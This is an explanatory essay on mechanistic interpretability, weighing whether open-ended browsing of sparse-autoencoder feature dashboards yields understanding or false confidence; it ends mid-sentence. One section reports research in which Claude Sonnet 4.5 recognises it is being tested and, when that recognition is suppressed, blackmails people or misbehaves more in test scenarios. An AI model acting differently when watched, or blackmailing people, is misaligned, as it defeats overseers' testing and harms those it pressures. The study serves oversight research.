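# Open-ended browsing of AI model features: does it build understanding or the illusion of it?

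## What a feature dashboard shows and how researchers browse one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers often do this by browsing web pages that each describe one small component of a language model. They look at the texts that activate the component, guess what it stands for and go on to the next page. Researchers disagree about how much anyone learns this way, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the pages contain and where the components come from.

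### Neurons, superposition and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is the model's activity at that point. A neuron is one number in that list, and it "fires" when the number is high. The natural way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and see what they have in common.

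A single neuron often doesn't represent any one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a very small language model at Anthropic, describes a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

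The usual explanation is superposition. A network may benefit from representing far more distinct things than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each thing its own direction, a particular mixture of all the neurons, instead of its own neuron. These directions overlap and interfere with one another. But most things are absent from most texts (Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in that small model), so two overlapping directions are seldom active together and the interference does little harm. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it looks like a jumble when someone examines it alone.

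Superposition is a hypothesis, and it is not the only possible reason a neuron responds to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with four equally likely things, A to D, that never occur together, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two things, even without superposition.

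A feature is a direction in a model's activity that seems to represent one thing. Many papers call it a "latent" because researchers use "feature" for several different ideas (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

If the meaningful units are directions, somebody has to find the directions, and the most popular tool for that is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that rewrites the model's activity as a short list of active features chosen from a very large dictionary. Let $x$ be the list of neuron values for one token. The SAE first encodes it, giving each feature $i$ a strength:

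$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$W_e$ is a table of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Then the SAE decodes, rebuilding the activity by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the features that are on:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average, over a great many tokens:

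$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Each $d_i$ has length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion of these activity vectors, from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

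That loss doesn't measure meaning or depend on what the model goes on to do with its activity, so a feature could reflect a regularity in the training text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text do. The dictionary also misses some of the activity, and dashboards don't show what is missing. When researchers replaced GPT-4's own activity with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions fell to the level of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

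### One dashboard, panel by panel

A feature dashboard is a page about one feature. Neuronpedia, an open-source site that the engineer Johnny Lin created, hosts a very large number of them. A reasonable example is the page for feature 1566 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The feature is related to the word "Golden" and comes from a dictionary of 16,384 features in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released.

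The core of any dashboard is the top-activating examples, the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. For this dictionary the site ran 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens, through the model. The top examples show only the peak of the feature's range, so readers have to guess at the rest and can be misled. Bricken and colleagues measured the whole range for a feature that fires on Arabic script, and found that 98% of the tokens were Arabic script where it fired strongly, compared with 25% where it barely fired. The top examples also can't reveal text that the feature misses. The Arabic feature fails to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", where a different feature fires instead.

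The dashboard next lists the words the feature promotes and suppresses. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next, and these lists show which scores the feature's direction raises or lowers most. For feature 1566, the promoted list includes "rod", "retriever" and an Arabic word for "gate", which fit "goldenrod", "golden retriever" and "Golden Gate". It also includes scraps of computer code, and the top entry is "Datuak", Basque for "data", which has no evident connection. The suppressed list ("send", "DEFINITION", "responsable") looks like noise. Some features have much cleaner lists. On Neuronpedia's page for a feature in the larger Gemma 2 27B, the label is "testing" and all ten of the most promoted tokens are forms of "test". Other features fall in between, such as a "density" feature whose list includes "density", "densities",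 "packs" and "Denny". "Packs" might belong there, but "Denny" has little in common with density except its first three letters.

These lists come from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which ignores the effect of any layers in between. The approximation is good in a one-layer model, which has none, but a feature in layer 20 of Gemma still has several layers after it. The lists also don't show how much the feature matters in a particular sentence. To show that on their dashboards, Bricken and colleagues deleted the feature from the activity, reran the model and underlined the tokens whose predictions got better or worse.

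The dashboard also gives the feature's firing frequency, which Neuronpedia calls activation density. For feature 1566 it is 0.053%. If that is a share of tokens, as it is in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the feature fired on about 2,500 of the 4.7 million tokens. Other tools count differently. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the share of texts in which the feature fires at least once, and by that measure 0.053% would mean about 20 passages. Neither measure shows how strong the firings were or whether they had anything in common. The frequency also depends on the sample, so a feature for legal Latin would look rare in one collection of text and common in another.

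The top of the page shows the label, a short phrase written by a language model. Feature 1566 has four labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is about the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco, GPT-4o mini's is about the term "Golden" in contexts of awards and achievements, and those from two Gemini models are about "Golden" followed by a team, an award or some other name. All four involve the word "Golden" but differ on what follows it, and none mentions the dog or the plant. The labels for feature 1625, in a larger dictionary for the same layer, disagree more. GPT-4o mini labelled it twice by the same method, first as website development and then as San Francisco tourist attractions. The promoted words ("interactive", "quizzes", "videos", "calculators") are things a website might offer, so the texts may well be tourism websites, but that is a guess.

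The labels come from automated interpretation. A program collects a feature's top-activating examples, often with the words it promotes, and asks a language model for a short description of the pattern. A model then tries to predict from the label where the feature fires, and the label is scored on how well those predictions match. The text shown to the labelling model varies. One of Neuronpedia's methods supplies 24 tokens around each peak. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) includes the five strongest passages plus five random ones from everywhere the feature fires, to give "a less-biased view". In one labelling attempt on Neuronpedia, the model had to describe, in 3 to 20 words, a pattern in top tokens that included "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG", which may have had no pattern. A label can also be wrong in scope, and it then looks the same on a dashboard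 as a correct one. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature for the word "stop" whose label restricts it to "stop" after "don't".

Last, there is a box where visitors can type their own text and see whether the feature fires. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that presents the site as a platform for SAE research, describes the box as crucial for checking whether a researcher has understood a feature, because top examples can mislead. A page for a feature in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, shows why such a check is useful. Both automatic labels are about academic matters, with mentions of theology, grammar and "Semifinalists". The promoted tokens are the fragments "blance", "antics", "inar", "porary", "pered" and "phis". Adding "sem", "tem" or "Mem" in front turns them into semblance, semantics, seminar, temporary, tempered and Memphis. The feature may track how a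 word begins and have nothing to do with academia. That explanation hasn't been tested, and typing in "Memphis" and "university" would be a start.

Visitors can use the box to test only the texts they think to type, and they mostly type ones that fit the theory they already have. The dashboards in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) avoid this limit by showing generated passages beside the real ones that activate the feature, so a reader can see whether it also fires on new text of the same kind.

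### Steering and probes

Besides reading features, researchers can use them to change the model, which is called steering. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the steps: encode the model's activity, raise or lower the number for one feature, decode, replace the original activity with the result and let the model continue. The best-known case is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, one of the millions that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when the company turned that feature up, the model's replies began to centre on the bridge.

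A linear probe works in the opposite direction from a dashboard. The researcher starts with a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on the model's activity to tell them apart. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes need carefully chosen data and pick up correlations that the model may not rely on. In their account, researchers using probes look for the components that fill a given role, while those using a decomposition such as an SAE start with the components and look for their roles.

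### Browsing and looking things up

Open-ended browsing means reading dashboards without first choosing a question or a test of success. Neuronpedia makes this easy with a button that opens a random feature and a search of 50 million entries by label. Bricken and colleagues included a browsable interface in their paper and suggested where to begin. They also browsed features themselves to judge whether an SAE had come out well. Because they had no satisfactory metric for this, they relied partly on "manual inspection", reading features to see whether they made sense. They reported that some features that at first seemed meaningless became clear on a closer look.

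Looking up starts from a question. The *sae-vis announcement post*, which introduces Callum McDougall's library for building dashboards, describes two kinds of display that roughly match the two habits. The feature-centric display gives each feature a page, with a menu for moving to the next. In the prompt-centric display, the user supplies a text and gets a list of the features that score highest on it. SAEfarer, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, is closer still to looking up. It ranks features by how they relate to a text classifier's predictions and errors, which gives a user who wants to know why the classifier fails on certain documents a place to start. The dashboards can be identical in all these cases, but the cases differ in whether the researcher could say, before opening one, what would count as an answer.

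At a minute a page, viewing all 16,384 features in the Gemma dictionary, which covers one layer of a small model, would take about 270 hours. Viewing the 50 million entries that can be searched on Neuronpedia would take about 95 years without sleep. Anyone who browses therefore sees only a sample, and much of what is in it depends on the labels and the search box.

Researchers fall into roughly three camps on whether the sampling is worthwhile. Some think browsing builds intuition and reveals structure no one had thought to look for. Olah and Jermyn point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences often work this way, and that people discovered cells many decades before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research. Others think browsing creates false understanding, because a person who expects a pattern can find one in almost any list of examples. A middle group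 would browse only briefly and to help with a task, which is close to the advice in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* to put immediately useful projects first.

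## The case for browsing without a set question

Defenders of browsing make four claims for it. They say that a young science has to describe things before it can measure them, that reading many features trains a researcher's judgement, that browsing turns up things nobody would have thought to test for, and that it is an easy way to generate hypotheses. They often make several of these claims at once, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against them. A person can accept one and reject the others, since browsing dashboards might give someone good ideas without making them a better judge of features.

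### Description before measurement

Chris Olah, who studied image models at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, has argued for description since at least 2020. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared its pictures of neurons to what people saw through early microscopes. According to the paper, microscopes had little effect on science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. That picture changed biology even though it wasn't a measurement.

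Olah and colleagues wanted people to judge interpretability as a natural science. Machine learning researchers tend to ask for a benchmark score, and human-computer interaction researchers tend to ask for user studies. *Zoom In* instead proposes making falsifiable claims about a particular network. Someone who understands how a small group of neurons works should be able to predict what will happen when they edit the weights between them.

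Olah and colleagues' main example is a family of neurons in the image model Inception v1 that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. They give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The photographs that activate the neurons most strongly contain curves, and so do images that the researchers generated to make them fire. When the researchers rotate a curve, one neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next angle starts. They also set the weights of a replacement detector by hand, based on their understanding of the original, and it behaved much like the original. The top-activating photographs provide only one of the seven arguments, so a person who looks only at those has done far less than the researchers did.

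In March 2024 Olah and Jermyn added an argument against starting with numbers. A single number hides most of what is in the data, which they illustrate with Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Numbers work well in mature fields because those fields have a short list of hypotheses to choose between. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy didn't have nuclear physics on the list, and measuring the existing candidates more carefully wouldn't have put it there. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is in the same position.

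Anthropic's researchers tried a different way of encouraging sparsity in SAEs, based on the tanh function, and the summary statistics looked promising. When they read the resulting features, they found that the statistics were misleading. Reading caught a mistake that a metric missed, but this is only one example, and it doesn't show how often the opposite happens.

Definitions, like metrics, can be premature. Olah gives an example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His team had defined a linear representation as one in which each feature has its own direction. After other researchers reported features that seem to need several dimensions, he realised that the definition had combined the idea that a feature is a single direction with the separate idea that features add up and scale in a simple way. He thinks the second idea matters much more. Any metric based on the old definition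 would have combined them too.

If description has to come first, the metrics that researchers end up trusting should mostly come from things somebody noticed by looking, and metrics adopted without that step should often mislead. Checking this properly will take years.

It is harder to tell whether an apparent pattern is real. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern so complex and detailed that it can't be noise, an artefact of the instrument or a reflection of some other source. Hooke's cells meet this standard, and would do so even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported them. Some saliency maps, which are images meant to show which parts of a picture a network relied on, fail it because much of their apparent structure comes from the original picture.

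Feature dashboards have the same weakness. A list of twenty passages about tax law has structure, but people wrote the passages, and the dashboard selected them because they activated the feature most strongly. By Olah and Jermyn's own rule, a coherent list isn't enough to show that the model represents tax law. They write that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

### Judgement from reading many features

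Olah and colleagues report that thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons convinced them that neurons, or sometimes other directions, are typically understandable, even though many had looked mysterious at first. They also report learning not to give up on a neuron too early.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave a related reason when it released a chat interface for Meta's Llama 3 8B in September 2024. Users could talk to the model, see which features had contributed to an answer and turn them up or down. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the only way to understand a technology in detail is to use it and see its strengths and weaknesses for yourself. Goodfire contrasted its interface with papers and feature browsers, so its argument supports experimenting more than reading. Someone who turns a feature up and sees nothing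 happen learns that their interpretation of it was incomplete, while someone who only reads the feature's dashboard has to go looking for that kind of correction.

The weak point in the case for browsing is feedback, which people usually need to improve their judgement. The belief that most neurons make sense could come from better judgement, or from getting used to finding an explanation for everything. If browsing trains judgement, experienced readers should be better than newcomers at predicting which new texts will activate a feature, or what steering with it will do. If it only trains confidence, experienced readers should be surer of their answers but no more accurate. Human studies can measure both accuracy and confidence.

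A rival account holds that researchers develop judgement by being wrong often and finding out quickly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued for organising research around measurable tasks. It advises researchers who have explored several times without confirming anything to switch to task-driven work, because the skills they learn there will make later exploration more productive. On this view, hours spent browsing would help much less than the same hours spent on problems with a clear answer.

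### Things nobody thought to look for

A linear probe can only find a concept that somebody has already named and collected examples of. Browsing doesn't have that limit, and the best early example is again from Inception v1. Some of its neurons respond to image patches that have fine detail on one side and are smooth on the other. Olah and colleagues, who call them high-low frequency detectors, hadn't anticipated these neurons and were confused by them at first, but the explanation turned out to be simple. The neurons seem to help the network find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus, which nobody was likely to have written a test for in advance.

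Even critics accept a version of this claim. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research but still calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, meaning they can surface hypotheses that researchers wouldn't have come up with. As an example, it cites features that track whether a model knows about a person or thing. It adds that a researcher who already knows what to study is better off building a dataset for it. This limited case for browsing doesn't depend on the stronger view, which some people hold, that breakthroughs can't be planned at all.

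The claim depends on the dictionary containing the surprising thing. Olah writes in Anthropic's updates that a dictionary of 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model, Claude, also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guesses that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Most would be very rare, and he compares them to dark matter, which astronomers can't observe directly. He considers rare features less important because they seldom matter. That is reasonable for coffee shops, but less reassuring to someone who hopes to find a rare and dangerous behaviour by browsing.

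To test whether browsing leads to surprising findings, researchers could write down what they expect to find, browse, and then count the confirmed findings that weren't on the list. They would also need to check whether a simpler method, such as reading the model's outputs, would have turned up the same things. Without the list, they would have to judge surprise from memory, and people are bad at remembering what they would have guessed.

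### Cheap hypotheses

The most modest defence of browsing is that an interpretation of a feature doesn't have to be right as long as it's quick and somebody tests it later. The reasoning behind Neuronpedia is similar. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes the engineering burden of producing, storing and labelling dashboards, even for a small model like GPT-2 Small, and argues that the research community should share it, as biologists share databases of genomes and proteins instead of each building their own. At the time of the post, the site already hosted more than 600,000 dashboards.

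The Neuronpedia team also expected to throw away much of what they built. They imagined building a viewer for one hypothesis and dropping it once several researchers had checked the idea, and they said the site would be doing well if it kept making itself obsolete. Similarly, they said that if SAEs turn out to be no good, the site should help people discover this as soon as possible. So their case for browsing doesn't require SAEs to work.

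Goodfire produced some hypotheses of this kind. Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire conjectured that the model spreads some features over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of them. It also found groups of "echo" features that respond to similar inputs. Turning up one of them was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often meant turning down several. Goodfire suggested that this may be self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for the missing feature. Both conjectures are specific enough to test, but they came from changing features and watching the result, because reading dashboards can't distinguish two features that look the same on them.

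How much cheapness is worth depends on the cost of testing. Suppose a reading takes $r$ hours, a proper test takes $t$ hours and a fraction $p$ of the readings are correct. Each correct hypothesis then costs

$$\frac{r + t}{p}$$

hours. If a reading takes ten minutes, a test takes eight hours and one reading in five is correct, the cost is about 41 hours. If readings took no time at all it would still be 40. But if half the readings were correct, it would fall to about 16. So unless tests are also quick, the accuracy of the readings matters much more than their speed. The claim predicts that browsing produces more confirmed hypotheses per hour than the alternatives, including reading a model's written reasoning, which is where Google DeepMind's researchers often start.

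### How Jack Lindsey's team works

The strongest current example of research without a fixed goal comes from a five-person team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey. This account of their work comes from Google DeepMind, and Lindsey helped by comparing his approach with DeepMind's. The team picks an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries everything on it. They look at features, train probes, steer the model, write the opening words of its answers and follow their curiosity until they think they understand it. Often, but not always, they can then turn what they learned into a task with a measurable result. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

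Lindsey's team and Google DeepMind take fairly similar approaches, since both end with a test. Google DeepMind would limit the exploration, ideally to two weeks with at most one extension, and drop the project if no test can be found, while Lindsey's team lets the exploration run on. Google DeepMind considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploratory work and describes two of its projects.

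#### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known project concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Google DeepMind says the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often in test scenarios.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its report on the model's testing, describes how the model became more likely during training to say that a scenario looked like a test. In one set of 100 scenarios that tempt the model to do things like delete audit evidence, it said so over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. This behaviour, rather than a dashboard, led the researchers to ask whether the model might also recognise tests without saying so, and what it would do if they suppressed that recognition.

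The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activity to suppress, four of which were SAE features. They ran the same texts through an early version of the model and the final one, and ranked the features by how much their activity had grown. On the tempting scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first. The top ten also included features for word fragments, JSON field names and JavaScript code, so somebody had to read the list and decide which entries mattered. The researchers found six more features by looser searching, for example by checking what was active when the model called something a test.

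The researchers found the other four directions without an SAE. They gave the model a pair of short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", recorded its activity on the last token of each, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is called a contrastive steering vector.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, though for most directions the rate was between 1% and 5% or zero. Google DeepMind summarizes this as a rise from 0% to roughly 8%. Anthropic also suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the model.

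The 8% figure comes from the most effective direction on one set of scenarios and doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, and in a set about financial crimes it stayed at zero. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios without steering. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions combined recognising a test with behaving ethically, in which case suppressing them would weaken both.

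Browsing features played a modest part in this. Ten of the 14 directions were features, but the researchers found them by searching for something specific, and mostly used the ranked lists to narrow down the dictionary. Google DeepMind says a contrastive vector made from a single pair of prompts worked best, and that SAEs didn't beat it despite years of effort on them. The comparison is a bit loose, because Anthropic standardized the strength of the features but not of the contrastive vectors, and tuned the overall strengths by hand. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the feature for fake content caused several kinds of bad behaviour, but so did the vector for fictional scenarios, which took only two sentences to make.

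The part of the project most like open-ended browsing, in which the researchers read the ranked lists for other kinds of text, produced less famous results. On questions about the model's opinions, the feature whose activity fell most was about AI self-reflection. Anthropic suggests that training may have made the model less inclined to reflect on itself, a hypothesis that took little effort to find and that no one had set out to test.

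Lindsey also had a good reason not to make misbehaviour the target from the start. If researchers searched for whatever direction made the model misbehave most, they would probably find one that simply makes models behave badly, and they would learn nothing about tests from it. Aiming to suppress the recognition of tests wasn't enough either, because many directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. They had to explore to find out what the different directions were doing. The question is still relevant, as Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely separates tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

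#### The assistant direction

The second project started with a vaguer question about the nature of the "Assistant", the character that a chat model plays when it talks to users. Christina Lu led the project under Lindsey through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then noticed that the first principal component of the activity they were studying (the direction along which it varies most) seemed to correspond to the Assistant.

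This let the team test whether holding the model's activity at a high value along this direction would make it resist attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, and make it less prone to strange flattery, without making it less capable. Google DeepMind thinks the test was valuable because it tied the idea to something concrete, but that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had tried to invent such tasks at the beginning. Lu's paper had not yet come out when Google DeepMind described the project, so at that point the project was evidence that exploration can lead to a good question, but not yet evidence that the method worked.

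Nothing in this account involves reading feature dashboards. Principal components are a standard statistical tool and don't need an SAE. So the project supports exploring without a set task, but it provides little evidence for or against browsing features.

### When the approach is supposed to work

Google DeepMind gives two reasons why Lindsey's team can explore this freely. The team is among the first to study the insides of new frontier models and has private data such as transcripts from training, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting. It also has very good research taste, meaning a sense of which leads are worth following. Google DeepMind expects that many other researchers lack these advantages and would keep the time limits for those researchers.

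Olah and Jermyn rely on a similar condition when they say that interpretability still has many undiscovered patterns that are obvious once someone looks. In mature fields, they say, people have generally found the obvious patterns already. If they are right, browsing should be most useful on a new kind of model and become less useful with each year that people spend studying it.

Public dashboards fit this condition badly. Neuronpedia's first SAE dashboards were for GPT-2 Small, which Google DeepMind considers too small and too different from current models to be good for open exploration. Goodfire had withdrawn its Llama 3 interface by February 2026. Only developers can see the internals of most of the newest and least explored models, so a small number of company employees have the best conditions for browsing. Most other people browse models that have already been explored.

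## How browsing can produce false understanding

The case for browsing depends on readers being mostly right about the features they read, or on somebody catching their mistakes. Critics doubt both. A dashboard can mislead a careful reader even when every number on it is correct, because of which texts it shows, where those texts came from, and how many other dashboards the reader saw before stopping at this one.

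### What the strongest examples leave out

In an invented example, a feature fires 10,000 times in a collection of text, and its dashboard shows the 20 strongest firings. All 20 are passages about bridges, so a reader labels the feature "bridges". But only 3,000 of the 10,000 firings relate to bridges. The others are weaker firings on tunnels, ferries, dental work and the verb "connect". The feature also stays off for 47,000 of the collection's 50,000 mentions of bridges.

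Precision is the share of a feature's firings that fit its label, and sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{3{,}000}{10{,}000} = 30\% \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{3{,}000}{50{,}000} = 6\%$$

Someone who has seen only the dashboard would probably guess that the feature's precision and sensitivity are both close to 100%. The guess about precision is based on 20 of 10,000 firings, selected because they were unusual. The guess about sensitivity has no evidence behind it, because the dashboard shows only texts that made the feature fire.

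A random sample would quickly expose the first mistake. Among 20 firings drawn at random, about six would concern bridges, and the chance that all 20 would is less than one in ten billion. To find the second mistake, the reader has to take 20 sentences about bridges and check how many activate the feature. On average, about one would.

The label "bridges" still has some value. If the collection has 10 million tokens, mentions of bridges make up about 0.5% of it but 30% of the feature's firings, so the feature fires far more often on bridges than elsewhere. Strength matters too, because a feature that fires ten times as strongly changes the model's activity ten times as much. Suppose the bridge firings have an average strength of 10 and the others an average of 1. Bridges then account for 81% of the feature's total strength, and one could reasonably say that the label describes most of what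 the feature does. But weighting by strength doesn't change the feature's sensitivity. The model must process the other 47,000 mentions of bridges some other way, and the page doesn't show how.

Real SAE features make both kinds of error. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word in the Gemma Scope SAEs. In SAEs that allow only a few active features per token, these features tended to be precise but miss many words. In SAEs that allow more, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. They also note that most work on SAE features relies mainly on the top-activating examples, and that the more rigorous studies usually measured only precision. Other researchers have since measured sensitivity directly.

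### One slice of language

The phrase "interpretability illusion" comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is an older Google model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers for other programs to use. At the time, researchers often interpreted one of its neurons by reading the sentences in a collection of text that gave the neuron its highest values, much as people now read feature dashboards.

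The study repeated this with four collections of text instead of one: Quora questions, questions paired with passages that might answer them, Wikipedia, and a corpus of books. For each neuron, people read the sentences that activated it most in each collection and looked for a common pattern. If the neuron encoded one simple concept, the pattern should have been the same every time. But a neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one collection while actually encoding something far more complex. The same happened with linear combinations of neurons, so the problem wasn't limited to polysemantic neurons. An SAE feature is also a direction made from many neurons, so the result still worries people who read feature dashboards.

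The explanation is partly geometric. BERT places each sentence at a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a neuron's value is the sentence's position along one axis. The top-activating sentences are the ones furthest along that axis. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie near one another, and each collection of text fills only part of the space, so the top-activating sentences in a collection are often close together and therefore often about the same thing.

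Something similar happens with places on a map. Towns in the far north-east of a country tend to be close together, so they probably share an accent and a climate. Someone who had seen only that country might conclude that "north-east" means that accent. That conclusion would be wrong in another country, where the north-eastern towns would share a different accent.

The study attributes the illusion to this geometry and to common text collections, which cover only a small part of the sentences possible in English. It also attributes some of it to the people reading the sentences, who sometimes misjudged what a list had in common. The study classifies concepts by how widely they apply, since a direction can follow a concept across all text, only within one collection, or only in one small region of the space. A list of top examples from a single collection looks the same in all three cases.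 The study's main practical advice is to test any hypothesis about a neuron or direction on several datasets.

#### Does this apply to SAE features?

Some of the argument is weaker for SAE features than for BERT's neurons. Every sentence has some position along a neuron's axis, so even a meaningless direction has a top-20 list. An SAE feature is off for almost every token, so its firing is some evidence that a text has something in common with the other texts on which it fires. Researchers also built SAEs to avoid relying on neurons that respond to unrelated things, so finding the illusion in neurons doesn't show that a typical SAE feature produces it to the same degree.

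The narrowness of the text is still a problem, and in one way it is worse, because an SAE also learns its features from a collection of text. The dashboard then illustrates those features with passages from a collection that may be the same one. A kind of text that is missing from both can't produce a feature or correct a wrong label. Neuronpedia's sample for the Gemma dictionary was under five million tokens, and models released in 2025 and 2026 are used heavily for long coding sessions and tool use, which look very little like a sample of web pages. A feature that seems to be about apologies on web pages may do something else when a model is reporting a failed test.

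The geometric argument probably applies to newer models, since they also tend to give similar texts similar activity. If so, even an untrained direction could have a coherent list of top examples, which is why some researchers compare real dictionaries with random controls. The advice to use several datasets applies unchanged to SAE features.

### Striking features and chance

A person who reads one dashboard chosen in advance and finds a clear pattern learns more than a person who reads thousands and remembers the best ones, even if the patterns look equally clear. Suppose a meaningless feature has a 1 in 500 chance of showing a list that looks striking. In a dictionary of 16,384 meaningless features, about 33 would look striking. A talk or blog post could present only those 33, leaving its audience unaware of the other 16,351.

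In April 2024, some SAE researchers made fun of this with an April Fools' post about a few features that supposedly revealed deep structure in a model. The post says one feature fires on sacred Christian texts, and the researchers add that features like it remind them to look on the bright side of life. Another stands for perseverance and loyalty in the face of struggle, which the researchers say they confirmed with GPT-4. A third responds to events that *The Simpsons* predicted. One of its top examples describes first contact with aliens in 2025, which the show hadn't predicted and which hadn't happened, but the researchers keep the label. Three more respond to criticism of effective altruism, criticism of that criticism, and criticism of the criticism of that criticism.

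In the best joke, a feature fires at only four strengths. The researchers match each strength to a symbol in Morse code and get the message "let me out of the box", repeated several times. Four strengths can be matched to four symbols in 24 ways, so a determined reader has 24 chances to find a message in each such feature. Another feature fires on DNA and seems uninterpretable, so they keep showing more of the surrounding text until the feature turns out to respond to the DNA of Japanese varieties of the brown rat. Real researchers also widen the context when a feature is hard to read, and this often helps. But each time they get another chance to find a pattern, and they stop when they find one.

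The post also mocks one argument for browsing by pointing out that the people who have spent the most time with dashboards are the most convinced that features reveal something important about the model. This would happen if dashboards taught people a lot, but also if only people who were already convinced kept reading them.

The joke doesn't measure how many real features are nonsense, and the researchers end by recommending real SAE work and Neuronpedia. But it does show how little a reader can tell from a few selected features with confident descriptions. Choosing the features at random by computer, and reporting how many someone read, would remove most of the problem. People who look for patterns in charts have the same difficulty, and experiments have measured how often the patterns they find are false.

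### A short label and the feeling of understanding

A label such as "bridges" leaves out which mentions of bridges activate the feature, what else activates it, and what the model does differently when the feature is active. Readers may not notice these gaps because the label is quick to read and sounds complete. Psychologists have studied a similar failure in people's beliefs about everyday objects.

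People often overestimate how well they understand the way things work, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that the ratings fell strongly along the way and that many participants were shocked by how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. According to Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*,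 other researchers have found the same effect with many topics, in children and in experts, although psychologists still don't agree on its cause.

Keil suggested four causes, and feature dashboards seem to have all of them:

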